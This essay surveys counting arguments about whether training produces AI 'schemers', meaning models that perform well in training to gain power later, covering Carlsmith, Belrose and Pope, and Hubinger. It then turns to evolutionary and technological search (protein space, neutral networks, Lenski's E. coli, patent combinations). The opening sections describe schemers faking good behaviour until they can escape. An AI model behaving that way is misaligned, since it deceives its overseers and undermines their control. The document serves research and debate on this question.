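Carlsmith uses the word *schemers* for AIs that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in a game. To score highly without scheming, the model has to want something specific, such as the coins, something that almost always accompanies the coins, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for all time. Whatever its goal, it will collect the coins now so that it can pursue that goal later. If we count by possible goals, there are more high-scoring schemers than other high-scoring models, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

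This is a better argument than one about all possible minds, because it counts only the designs that would do well in training. Counting all possible minds is like arguing that nobody can build a car because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. But Carlsmith doesn't endorse even the better version, which he calls the *strict* counting argument. It would work if training were equally likely to pick each high-scoring model, and he sees no good reason to assume that. Similarly, a town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob may well eat at a Mexican restaurant if he prefers Mexican food.

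We can write the odds as a product of two ratios:

odds of a schemer = (number of schemers ÷ number of non-schemers) × (average chance of picking a given schemer ÷ average chance of picking a given non-schemer)

This is true of any process that picks one model from a finite set. Counting gives only the first ratio. In the ten-digit example, the other behaviours outnumber A by 512 to 1, but if the strings are equally likely, each has only 1/512 of A's chance, so the odds of getting A are even.

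Carlsmith gives an example in which the second ratio could cancel an enormous first one. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, a number he made up. If each step of training can rule out at least half of the remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome the imbalance, and he understands that a large training run may have more than a million. But training would have to rule out mostly schemer-like goals, and it isn't obvious that it would, since both kinds of model score well by assumption. Carlsmith hopes that schemers would do slightly worse, because they have to work out why behaving well serves their long-term plan and keep checking whether it's time to stop, and this effort might reduce their reward.

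Carlsmith does give weight to a looser version, the *hazy* counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still score highly. Unless we can explain why training would avoid them all, we should take the possibility seriously. He wouldn't reason this way about a model that performs well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since that depends on one peculiar goal. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal" but says it moves him. Overall, he put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its own situation, is somewhat more capable than a human, and was trained with the standard methods of the time.

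### Belrose and Pope's parody

Belrose and Pope reply with an argument of the same form whose conclusion is false. A neural network that has learned a general rule must give particular answers to problems it has never seen, while one that has only memorised its training examples can give any answers to them. More possible networks therefore memorise than generalise, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce one that memorises. Researchers call this failure *overfitting*, and many once expected it from any network with more parameters than training examples.

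Their example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add two numbers of up to four digits each. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. The training set contained 992 problems. The number of assignments that get all of those right is only about 4,267 digits shorter, and almost none of these assignments get even half of the other problems right. If training had picked one of them at random, with each equally likely, the network would have had no realistic chance of learning to add. But it did well on problems it hadn't seen.

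Networks that memorise exist. Goldstein and colleagues made some by rewarding networks for failing on a separate set of examples. These networks got nearly everything right in training but did no better than a coin toss on new examples. An ordinarily trained network got 98.5% of the new examples right, although the memorising networks were quite close to it in parameter space. So training avoids memorising networks that it could have reached.

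Belrose and Pope think this also refutes the hazy argument, because there are "lots of ways" to overfit too. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1%.

The parody refutes the inference from "most functions that fit the training data have this property" to "the trained network will probably have it", but it gives less support to the 0.1%. If a roulette wheel lands on red far too often, we learn that the wheel is biased, but not whether it also favours even numbers. To show that training is unlikely to produce schemers, Belrose and Pope need to say which properties it favours and why schemers lack them. They make a start by pointing out that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it detects a subtle clue that it could escape. They also argue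 that deep networks work like collections of shallow ones, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. This second reason is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because they can spread a long chain over many tokens.

They also argue that Huemer's repair fails here. If an AI had a separate slot for its goal, and the contents of that slot explained its behaviour, we might apply indifference to the contents. But they think an AI learns many habits that depend on context, and that its "goal" is our summary of those habits. Belrose later explained that this argument was a fallback for readers who still accept some principle of indifference. Several of those readers objected that people do seem to have goals inside them, and that people scheme. One gave the example of a chess program. We could predict its moves from a list of its habits, such as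 when it moves a pawn or takes a knight, but it is much shorter to suppose that it is trying to win.

### What the replies count

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger answered that the parody counts the wrong things. He gave the example of a learner that is shown some points on a straight line and must either discover the line or memorise the points. He rejected the argument that the learner will memorise because there is only one way to implement a line but endless ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. Many different programs draw the same line, he said, since you can always take the shortest and add useless comments to it.

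Another commenter gave a numerical example, in which a network can store one megabyte, or eight million bits. If the network memorises its training data in a table that takes up half of this, four million bits are free, which makes 2 to the power of 4,000,000 possible networks. If it uses a rule that takes up one kilobyte, 7,992,000 bits are free, so the networks that use the rule outnumber the others by a factor of 2 to the power of 3,992,000. Counting programs therefore predicts that training on addition will find the rule, as it does, while counting functions predicts the opposite. The commenter warned, though, that the free bits need only be idle during training. If there is a simple way to tell training from real use, some of them could affect the network's behaviour later, and then this kind of count gives no strong reason to expect good behaviour.

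Belrose and Pope had also parodied arguments from simplicity. In their parody, an overfitted network looks simpler than one that does sums, because it could give the same answer to everything outside its training set. Measured by program length, addition is simpler. The overfitted network has to tell its 992 training problems from the other pairs, and if the problems follow no pattern, picking them out of 100 million takes about 18,000 bits. A rule for addition is far shorter in any ordinary programming language.

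One critic objected that Hubinger's measure isn't indifferent, because it assumes that short programs are more likely. He replied that it comes from treating each digit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both descriptions are accurate, because when digits are chosen that way, a program that needs fewer of them is more likely to come up. The main disagreement is over whether this reasoning applies to neural networks. Belrose wrote that she was counting functions directly and denied that program length is the right way to describe what networks learn. Hubinger claimed only that this basic style of reasoning is sound, not that he had proved deception is likely.

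Even if program length is the right measure, it isn't clear what it implies about goals. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay compared a program that states the goal "helpfulness" with a shorter one that states no goal and uses whatever digits are in memory. The shorter program's goal could be "aardvark", "abacus" or any other word, so the reader argued that counting and simplicity both favour an arbitrary goal. The argument assumes that the AI is already clever enough to behave well in training whatever its goal is. The same reader agreed that counting gives negligible evidence about systems that can't yet scheme in this way.

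A second reader asked what counting adds once we weight everything by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. He also described how Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to correct this, although an astronomical number of bizarre rules would also have fitted those episodes. The AI's mistake supports the worry that training can instil the wrong goal, but the fact that so small a change corrected it suggests that the wrong goals which actually turn up are few and fairly easy to understand.

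Carlsmith counts goals, Belrose and Pope's parody counts functions, and Hubinger counts programs. But training changes a network's parameters. Hubinger was willing in principle to count parameter settings, but thought nobody understood them well enough to do it properly. There is some evidence about them. For example, in experiments by Mingard that Carlsmith cites, random settings of a small network produced simple functions more often than complicated ones.

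The argument was still going on in May 2026. *Counting arguments in AI safety* compares choosing a measure to choosing a map projection. Greenland looks almost as big as Africa on a Mercator map, and friendly goals may likewise look rare or common depending on how we lay out the space of goals. A commenter replied that minds which value human happiness make up a small share of the space under almost any measure, unless we build in very specific information to favour them. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, because it treats the measure itself as if it were drawn at random. Training also supplies a great deal of very specific information.

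The author's best example is that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, only a minute fraction would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet clever animals with legs are common, because natural selection favours legs in many settings. (Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, likewise compares such reasoning about AI with creationist arguments.) The author conceded that a count gives some evidence, but less the further it is from how developers train real systems. The commenter estimated, off the top of his head, that a superintelligent network with random parameters would have a vanishingly small chance of being friendly, one built on a pretrained model about 20%, and one that had also gone through later training perhaps 50%. Almost all of the difference between these estimates comes from facts about training.

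### When a count is evidence

A count of possible designs tells us what to expect when we know that the process picking a design spreads its choices over the ones we counted. People build lotteries to meet this kind of condition, but gas in a box meets it naturally, because collisions keep moving its molecules through their possible arrangements. Far more of those arrangements are spread out than bunched in one corner, so we can safely predict that the gas will be spread out.

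The spread doesn't have to be even, as long as we can put a limit on how uneven it is. Suppose schemers outnumber other high-scoring models by 1,000 to 1, and we know that training is never more than ten times as likely to pick a given non-schemer as a given schemer. The odds of getting a schemer are then at least 100 to 1. But if training could favor a given non-schemer by as much as a million to one, the odds could be as low as 1 to 1,000, and we can conclude very little from the count alone. A claim about what most goals would lead an agent to do needs the same kind of limit before we can use it to forecast what the agents people build will do.

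Engineers set a new neural network's parameters at random from a distribution they choose, so a count weighted by that distribution is good evidence about the network before training. It correctly predicts that an untrained language model will produce gibberish. Settings that produce fluent English are extraordinarily rare by the same measure, yet developers now routinely reach them through training. Settings that produce human-like motives could be just as rare and still be reachable, or training could lead to other rare settings instead. The outcome depends on where the small steps of training lead from the random start.

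## How evolution searches by small steps

In 1969 the biologist Frank Salisbury argued that the theory of evolution had a problem explaining proteins, the chain molecules that carry out most of a cell's chemistry. There are far more possible proteins than Earth has had time to make, so he calculated that mutation had a vanishingly small chance of producing a useful one. The argument that a randomly chosen AI would be alien has the same form, with possible minds in place of possible proteins.

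The usual answer is that evolution finds proteins by *incremental search* rather than by drawing them at random. It makes each new design by slightly changing an existing one, and keeps some of the results. Biologists can count the designs involved, make some of them in the laboratory and rerun the search from an earlier point. No one can yet do any of this with minds in general.

### Fitness landscapes

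A *fitness landscape* is a space of designs in which each design has a score and neighbours differ by one change. The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the idea in 1932. He imagined a species with 1,000 genes, each with ten versions, giving 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. Each combination has 9,000 neighbours, because any of the 1,000 genes can change to any of nine other versions. The score is *fitness*, roughly the number of surviving offspring that a creature with those genes tends to leave.

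Wright drew the landscape as a contour map, with good combinations of genes as peaks and bad ones as valleys. Selection moves a population uphill, since fitter variants leave more descendants. The population stops at a peak, where every neighbour is worse, even if a much higher peak stands on the other side of a valley. Wright thought the central problem of evolution was how species get from lower peaks to higher ones. According to *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution*, the historian William Provine found that Wright used three incompatible versions of this diagram during his career. In the simplest version, each point is one combination of genes.

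The map can also mislead because it has only two dimensions. A point on a square grid has four neighbours, whereas each of Wright's combinations had 9,000. Suppose each neighbour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fitter, independently of the others. A design with four neighbours has a 0.999⁴, or 99.6%, chance of being a peak, meaning that none of its neighbours is fitter. With 9,000 neighbours, the chance is 0.999⁹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 8,000. Real neighbours aren't independent, and a well-adapted creature may have very few fitter ones. But a search with thousands of possible directions is still less likely to get stuck than the map suggests.

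### From WORD to GENE

The biologist John Maynard Smith answered Salisbury in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space* (1970) with a word game that Lewis Carroll had published in 1879. The player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every word along the way must be a real one. WORD becomes GENE in four steps, through WORE, GORE and GONE.

In the analogy, the words stand for working proteins and the letters for amino acids, the smaller molecules that link into a chain to form a protein. There are 20 common kinds of amino acid. The most common small mutation swaps one amino acid for another. Maynard Smith imagined all possible chains arranged in a *protein space*, where two chains are neighbours if a single swap turns one into the other.

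Every step has to produce a working protein because a broken one usually disappears before it can change again. Suppose a protein would be better with two swaps, but either swap alone ruins it. If each swap happens in one birth in a billion, both happen together in only one birth in 10¹⁸. The swaps could also happen one after the other, but selection usually removes creatures with the first before the second occurs. Maynard Smith accepted that double steps may occasionally happen, but thought they were too rare to matter much.

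Some words can't be reached in this way. ALSO and ALTO can be changed into each other, but not into any other word. *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (Maynard Smith, 1962) made an earlier version of the argument and compared such isolated cases to the wheel and the magnet, which Maynard Smith thought evolution couldn't build however useful they would be. An engineer who can assemble a whole design at once doesn't need every intermediate to work. Maynard Smith suggested that people might learn to make the DNA for proteins that evolution can't reach and put it into farm animals, which could then eat nylon and polythene.

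### How sparse can working designs be?

Suppose a protein has *N* one-step neighbours, and a fraction *f* of them work, meaning they are at least as good as the original in some environment. According to Maynard Smith, evolution can continue only if *fN* is greater than 1.

We can see why by counting outwards from one working protein. It has *fN* working neighbours on average, each of those has about *fN* more, and so on. If *fN* is 1/2, the expected total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds 2, so the search soon runs out of places to go. If *fN* is 2, the number roughly doubles with each step and passes a million after 20 steps. (This ignores routes that lead back to proteins already counted, which are rare at first in such a large space.)

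Even when *fN* is above 1, some working proteins may be cut off. An editor of the 1962 volume added a formula for their share, *p*:

*p* = exp[(*p* − 1)*fN*]

The formula assumes that working proteins are scattered at random. A protein is cut off if all of its working neighbours are cut off too, and the formula averages over how many working neighbours it might have. If the average number of working neighbours, *fN*, is 2, about 20% of working proteins are cut off. If *fN* is 5, only 0.7% are cut off.

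A protein of 100 amino acids is one of 20¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 10¹³⁰. But it has only 100 × 19 = 1,900 neighbours, because each position can change to any of 19 other amino acids. The condition therefore requires a little more than one working neighbour in 1,900. Maynard Smith adjusted this to about one in 1,000, because a change to one letter of DNA can turn a given amino acid into only some of the others. Neither fraction depends on the 10¹³⁰ possible proteins that made the search look hopeless.

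The condition applies only to the neighbours of proteins that already work, so working proteins can be far rarer than one in 1,000 in the space as a whole. Suppose that a chain of 100 amino acids works only if it contains no amino acids except two particular kinds. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such chains, or about 10³⁰, which is one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the space and too few to find by drawing chains at random. Yet each of them has 100 working neighbours, one for each position, and can be turned into any other in at most 100 steps. Human-like minds could be just as rare, and a process that started from one could still keep producing others by small changes.

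In 1970, Maynard Smith thought a neighbour of a working protein was almost certainly more likely to work than a random chain, but he couldn't say by how much. He thought his condition held partly because evolution had evidently happened, and partly because biologists were finding that many amino-acid swaps made little or no difference to what a protein does. He also pointed out that the condition doesn't explain the origin of life, since the first proteins had no working predecessors to modify.

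### Looking for proteins at random

*Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001), by Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak, describes the random draw that Salisbury had thought hopeless. They made about 6 × 10¹² proteins, each a random chain of 80 amino acids, and looked for any that would stick to ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They washed the proteins past ATP that was fixed in place and kept the ones that stuck. Each protein was still attached to the RNA that carried the instructions for making it, so they could copy that RNA to make more of those proteins, and repeat the process.

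Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, reports that 6.2% of the collection bound ATP after eight rounds. Keefe and Szostak had found four new kinds of ATP-binding protein, which looked unrelated to one another and to any known protein in living things. They estimated that about one random chain in 10¹¹ can bind ATP. At that rate the collection should have held about 60 ATP-binding proteins, which implies that the procedure missed most of them.

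Brem adds that the attached RNA seems to have helped the early successful chains bind ATP, so 10¹¹ chains without RNA might not include one that binds ATP. Binding a molecule is also one of the simpler things a protein can do. But a chain that fails to bind ATP may do something else useful. *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life* dismisses 20¹⁰⁰ and similar numbers as "straw men" and argues that many routes lead to useful proteins.

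In the second half of the experiment, Keefe and Szostak searched by small steps. They mutated the survivors and selected again, and the share that bound ATP rose to 34%. The eight proteins they then studied closely had about 80% of their sequence in common. The best of these bound ATP, which is a nucleotide, at least a thousand times more tightly than it bound other nucleotides.

A chain of 80 amino acids has 80 × 19 = 1,520 neighbours. If each neighbour had only a random chain's one in 10¹¹ chance of binding ATP, *fN* would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and only one ATP-binding protein in 66 million would have a neighbour that bound ATP. Selection would then have had no working mutants to favour. To satisfy the condition, a neighbour's chance of working has to be tens of millions of times higher than a random chain's, and in this experiment working mutants were common enough to take over. The share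 of working designs in the whole space was therefore a very poor guide to their share among the neighbours of a working design.

### Neutral sets

Many mutations change a molecule's sequence without changing what it does. All the designs that produce the same form or behaviour make up a *neutral set*. A search can drift through a neutral set without losing fitness, because selection doesn't favour any member over another.

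Drift matters because it changes a protein's neighbours. Suppose a protein of 100 amino acids undergoes one harmless swap. It still has 1,900 neighbours, but 1,881 of them are new. The other 19 are the original protein and the 18 variants that differ from it only at the swapped position, which were already neighbours. A protein that seems to have stopped evolving may therefore drift to within one step of a protein that was once several steps away. Most of the new neighbours will function much like the old ones, but over a long drift a few may not.

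Biologists have studied this most in RNA, a chain made from four kinds of unit. The chain folds back on itself, and the fold strongly affects what it can do. Computers can predict the fold, and in the 1990s Peter Schuster and colleagues used such predictions to argue that the neutral set of a common fold extends across the whole space and passes close to the neutral sets of other folds. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* reports that the theorist Andreas Wagner argued that similar results should hold wherever evolution works on sequences made from a fixed set of units.

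For very short chains, researchers can check every case. Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues (2011), in *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes*, used a computer to fold all 4¹² chains of 12 units, nearly 17 million. Those that folded produced only 57 shapes. However, the neutral sets were split into 645 separate networks, about 11 for each shape, and a search that moves by harmless single changes can't cross from one network to another. A chain of 12 has only 36 neighbours. Longer chains have more, which gives a search more ways around an obstacle, and theorists expect their neutral sets to be mostly connected.

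Even a connected network can be hard to cross. The evolutionary theorist Sergey Gavrilets calls such landscapes "holey" because the working designs form a roughly level surface, with holes where designs fail. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* returns to the word game and finds that most four-letter words belong to one giant network. The route from WORD to GENE runs through a densely connected part of it, but the route from OPUS to ARTS, by way of ONUS, ANUS and ANTS, follows a narrow ridge where nearly every change produces nonsense. A population on the ridge keeps losing offspring to these failed changes, so it is unlikely to get across, even though every step is a real word.

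### A path between two unrelated molecules

In 2000 Erik Schultes and David Bartel, biologists at the Whitehead Institute, tested how close two neutral sets could come to each other. They chose two *ribozymes*, RNA molecules that speed up a chemical reaction. One came from the hepatitis delta virus and cuts itself at a particular place. The other joins another piece of RNA to its own end, and came from an earlier laboratory search through random RNA, so the two had no common ancestor. Their sequences matched no better than chance, and their folds had nothing in common.

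Schultes and Bartel designed and made a chain that could take either fold. It was 42 changes away from the joining ribozyme and 44 from the cutting one. It carried out both reactions, though poorly. The cutting reaction ran 70 times as fast as it does unaided, and the joining reaction 460 times as fast. Changing one unit made the chain 90 times better at joining, and changing a different unit made it 120 times better at cutting. With one more change each, the cutting version came within a factor of two of the original cutting ribozyme, and the joining version came within a factor of 15 of the original joining one. These two versions were four changes apart.

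They then built paths from this crossing point back to the two original ribozymes, changing at most two units at a time. Each path changed nearly half of the molecule's units, but activity could stay within a factor of seven of the original's along the whole path. *Mapping the Conformational Landscape of the Neutral Network of RNA Sequences* re-examined these molecules in 2022 and puts the number of possible chains of this length at about 2 × 10⁵². Any two of these chains are at most 88 mutations apart.

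The experiment shows that a path exists, but Schultes and Bartel found it by working towards a known destination and replacing any step that lost too much activity. The chain in the middle is also much worse at both jobs than the originals, so crossing there isn't strictly neutral. Schultes and Bartel suggested that evolution could still cross if the new ability were worth more than the loss of the old one, and that a second copy of the gene could later restore the old ability.

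Later experiments have found both easier and harder crossings. Rotrattanadumrong and Yokobayashi (2022), in *Experimental exploration of a ribozyme neutral network*, took two working ribozymes that differ by 16 mutations and measured all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of those mutations. The 16 changes can be made one at a time in about 21 trillion orders. They found an extensive network of neutral paths, though they noted that other recent experiments had failed to find large neutral networks. *Evolution of the substrate specificity of an RNA ligase ribozyme*, by contrast, reports that the intermediates between two ribozymes were less active than either end. The researchers thought this would make a stepwise crossing difficult for an organism with a low mutation rate, though they may not have found the best path.

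### Twelve populations and one invention

The experiments on ribozymes measured which steps are possible. Richard Lenski, a biologist at Michigan State University, has instead let a search run for decades. In 1988 he started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and fed them a limited supply of glucose. The liquid they grow in also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations none of the populations evolved the ability to use it, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that one population could use citrate by generation 31,500.

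*E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters of DNA, each of which can change to three others, so there are about 14 million possible one-letter changes. Billions of mutations are enough to produce a typical one of these many times. If one simple change to the ancestor had been sufficient, all twelve populations would probably have acquired it early.

That left two explanations. The ability might depend on an extremely rare kind of mutation that could have happened at any time, or on earlier mutations that had built up in this one population. Lenski's laboratory had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so the researchers could restart evolution from different dates and compare the results. If the mutation were merely rare, the starting date should make no difference.

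Bacteria from later generations were significantly more likely to evolve the ability to use citrate, though it was still very rare among them. In Blount (2011), *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Zachary Blount reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. If the ancestor's chance had been as high as one in 2.8 trillion per cell, he would have expected three citrate users and had only a 5% chance of seeing none. By about generation 20,000, the population had acquired at least one mutation that made the later step possible, according to Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*.

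Blount then read the DNA of 29 samples to find out what had happened. *E. coli* already has a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, but the gene is switched off when there is oxygen. A mutation copied a stretch of DNA next to itself, which put a copy of this gene under the control of a switch that stays on in oxygen. At first the bacteria could use citrate only weakly. Further copies of the same stretch made them better at it, and the population grew several times larger. The new ability came from rearranging parts the bacteria already had, and evolution then improved it by small steps.

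Thirty years into the experiment, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, noted that eleven of the twelve populations still couldn't use citrate. Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde think people have made too much of this. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, they argue that Lenski's strain lacks a working copy of a key gene, and that if he had started with another common laboratory strain, all twelve populations would probably have evolved the ability quickly. They may be right, which would make citrate use a less impressive invention. But their explanation depends on the starting strain, so it also implies that two strains of one species can have very different *reachable regions*, meaning the designs a search can arrive at from its starting point in the time it has.

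### Why common forms come first

Although the size of the space has hardly mattered so far, the size of a neutral set matters even to a search that only looks at neighbouring sequences. A form that many sequences produce is easier to find.

*Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* gives a small example from the genetic code. The DNA sequence ATG codes for the amino acid methionine, and nine one-letter changes to it are possible. One gives valine (GTG), two give leucine (TTG and CTG), and three give isoleucine (ATT, ATC and ATA). If all nine are equally likely, methionine changes to isoleucine three times as often as to valine, before selection acts.

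For RNA chains of 20 units, the most common fold has about 10¹⁰ times as many sequences as the rarest, according to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*. For chains of 100, the estimated ratio is more than 10⁵⁰.

*The Arrival of the Frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) uses mathematics and computer simulations to show how this affects an evolving population. To a first approximation, the probability that a mutation produces a given form is proportional to the share of all sequences that produce it, so forms with smaller shares take proportionally longer to appear. Suppose a population produces a million mutants in each generation. One new form has a share of one in a thousand, and a second, fitter form has a share of one in a billion. The first will appear about a thousand times in every generation, while the second will take about a thousand generations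 to appear once. By then the first may have spread through the whole population, because selection can't favor the fitter form until it appears.

As with the ten-digit strings and their behaviours, our measure can treat either all RNA sequences or all folds as equally likely. For RNA, researchers can compare the answers with nature. They found that choosing sequences at random gives a very good prediction of how often each fold occurs in living things, even though it ignores natural selection. Choosing folds at random gives a very different result. So counting possibilities can be good evidence about what a local search will find, provided we count the things that mutation changes.

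The count works for RNA because the neutral sets of common folds are spread so widely that the neighbours of most sequences are a fair sample of the whole space. Schaper and Louis found that this was only roughly true even for RNA, since neighbouring sequences resemble each other more than chance would predict. The count failed for the citrate users because a bacterium's chance of evolving the ability depended on which generation it came from, which no overall count of DNA sequences could have shown.

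Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) argue in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* that the most common forms tend to be simple and symmetrical. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), they describe this as a strong bias towards forms "with simple descriptions". The reasoning resembles the argument that short programs carry more weight. A structure made by repeating one part needs only a short set of instructions, which leaves the rest of the sequence free to vary, so many sequences produce it. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* lists evidence for such a bias in RNA folds and in models of how proteins assemble into larger complexes and how genes control cell division in yeast. This bias could explain why so many natural protein complexes are symmetrical.

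Most of this evidence comes from molecules and computer models of them. Nobody has measured the neutral set of a nervous system, let alone that of a human-like motive. A bias towards simple forms would favour human-like minds only if they were simple in the sense that many of the genomes within reach would build one.

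## How technology searches, and how AI designs descend from one another

Inventors, like evolution, mostly make new designs out of old ones. But a mutation changes one design slightly, whereas an inventor often joins working parts from several. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) gives the example of radio. In 1912 engineers combined the triode, an early vacuum tube, with other circuit parts to make an amplifier. With the amplifier, engineers could build an oscillator, which produces pure waves, and with both they could build a mixer, which shifts a signal from one frequency to another. Radio transmitters and receivers followed.

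The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term *adjacent possible* for everything one step away from what already exists. It grows as people explore it. Ten parts can form 45 pairs. An eleventh part adds ten more, and any useful pair can itself serve as a part. But at any given time, most of what people will eventually build lies outside the adjacent possible. In 1850, nobody could have built a radio by combining existing parts, because several of the parts it needed didn't exist yet.

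In *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur (2009) adds a second source of new parts. People occasionally discover a new natural phenomenon and use existing technology to build a device that harnesses it. He considers neither process Darwinian. In an essay for New Scientist (2009), he describes each technology as standing on a pyramid of earlier ones that made it possible.

In *An -ology of technology*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a reviewer of Arthur's book *The Nature of Technology* wondered who had ever seriously doubted that inventions have ancestors, and asked what the theory lets us predict. The complaint is fair, since knowing that inventions have ancestors tells us very little about which inventions to expect. We can learn more by using a computer simulation to remove some of the ancestors and see what inventors can no longer reach.

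### Growing circuits on a computer

Arthur and Wolfgang Polak wrote a program that invents logic circuits, which turn one pattern of zeros and ones into another. In most runs it started with a single part, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. At each step the program randomly wired together between two and twelve components, then compared the resulting circuit with a list of useful functions, such as flipping a digit or adding two numbers. If the circuit came closer to performing one of these functions than any existing circuit, or did the same job with fewer parts, the program kept it as a possible component for later circuits.

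We can count the possible functions of a circuit by writing each function as a table, with one row for each combination of input values. With *N* inputs there are 2ᴺ rows. If the circuit has *M* outputs, each row contains *M* digits, so the table contains *M* × 2ᴺ digits. Each digit can be 0 or 1, so the number of possible functions is 2 to the power of *M* × 2ᴺ. A circuit with one input and one output has four possible functions: copy the input, reverse it, always output 0, or always output 1.

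A circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers has 16 inputs and 9 outputs. Its table contains 9 × 65,536 = 589,824 digits, so it is one of more than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ functions of that size. Drawing tables at random would have practically no chance of finding it. Yet when Arthur and Polak gave the program a list of needs suited to adders, it produced a correct eight-digit adder within 64,000 steps.

They then removed one need from the list, the *full adder*, which adds two single digits and a digit carried over from the previous column. It has three inputs and two outputs, so it is one of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible functions. An adder for two-digit numbers has four inputs and three outputs, so it is one of 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. (These counts are only a rough guide to difficulty, because random wiring produces some functions much more often than others.) Without the full adder on the list, the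 program failed to find even the two-digit adder in a million steps. With it on the list, the program occasionally found the two-digit adder before the full adder, because intermediate circuits for one were also useful for the other.

Intermediate goals helped because large adders consist of smaller adders in a repeating pattern. When Arthur and Polak replaced the intermediate goals with random tables of the same size, the program did worse, and it often failed to reach complicated goals that were random tables. So a search by recombination can reach a tiny target in an enormous space if the target is made of simpler things that are useful on their own. Human-like minds may or may not be made this way. Sloman's reactive agent, which responds without comparing possible actions, is useful on its own and might be a stepping stone to one that deliberates, but there are no equally obvious stepping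 stones to human motives.

The choice of needs also affected how widely the program searched. With a long and varied list, it built many kinds of circuit but was slow to reach any particular complicated one. Some of these runs took more than 675,000 steps to produce a four-digit adder. With a short list of related needs, it quickly built large adders but few other circuits.

### Evidence from two centuries of patents

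Inventors choose which parts to combine, and patents record those choices. The US Patent Office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) studied the codes on American patents from 1790 to 2010 and found that 77% had at least two. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%.

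New codes appeared much more slowly after about 1870, but new combinations kept coming. About 60% of new patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had used, and this share stayed roughly constant for almost two hundred years.

Inventors who drew their codes at random would hardly ever repeat a combination. There are about 161,000 codes, which can form 13 billion pairs. Even if ten million earlier patents had each used a different pair, a random new pair would match one of them less than once in a thousand tries. Patents with a single code may account for much of the 40% that repeat an earlier combination, but they make up only 23% of all patents, so at least 17% of patents repeat a combination of two or more codes.

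Inventors also tend to combine things that are already close together. The Patent Office groups its codes into 474 classes, and about half of recent patents with several codes take all of them from one class. If the classes were the same size, two codes drawn at random would share a class once in 474 tries. Even the patent for recombinant DNA, which Youn and colleagues call an undeniable breakthrough, took 20 of its 24 codes from one class. Many distant combinations would also be useless, such as the espresso-making toothbrush that Youn and colleagues mention.

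The codes cover only what is new about an invention, examiners choose them, and many inventions are never patented. Still, these limitations seem unlikely to explain such a large departure from random drawing.

A combination can nevertheless be a much longer step than a mutation. Suppose two designs are strings of 20 binary digits, and an inventor joins the first half of one to the second half of the other. The result can differ from each parent in as many as ten places, whereas a single mutation changes one. But every digit in the new string comes from one of its parents. If both parents have a 0 in the third place, recombining them can't put a 1 there, so an inventor who needs a 1 has to make a new part.

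### What engineers can reach and evolution can't

In *Exploring Biological Intelligence through Artificial Intelligence and Radical Reimplementation*, Lehman and Stanley point out that evolution never produced a fast digital computer, although one might have made animals more intelligent. They say this is because evolution tinkers with earlier designs and can't revise a whole design at once. It may also have settled on one solution to a problem and left other workable ones untried.

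Engineers can work through designs that fail to reach one that works. If a protein needs two swaps at once, as in Maynard Smith's example, an engineer who understands it can make both together. A company can also pay for ten years of failed prototypes if it expects the eventual result to be worth it, while a species can't survive ten generations of nonviable offspring.

Engineers can also copy between lineages. A bat can't acquire feathers from a bird, but the builders of the first electronic computers could use vacuum tubes that other engineers had developed for radio. So the computer had ancestors, even though evolution could not have supplied them. Engineers can take longer steps than evolution can, and some lead to things unlike anything alive.

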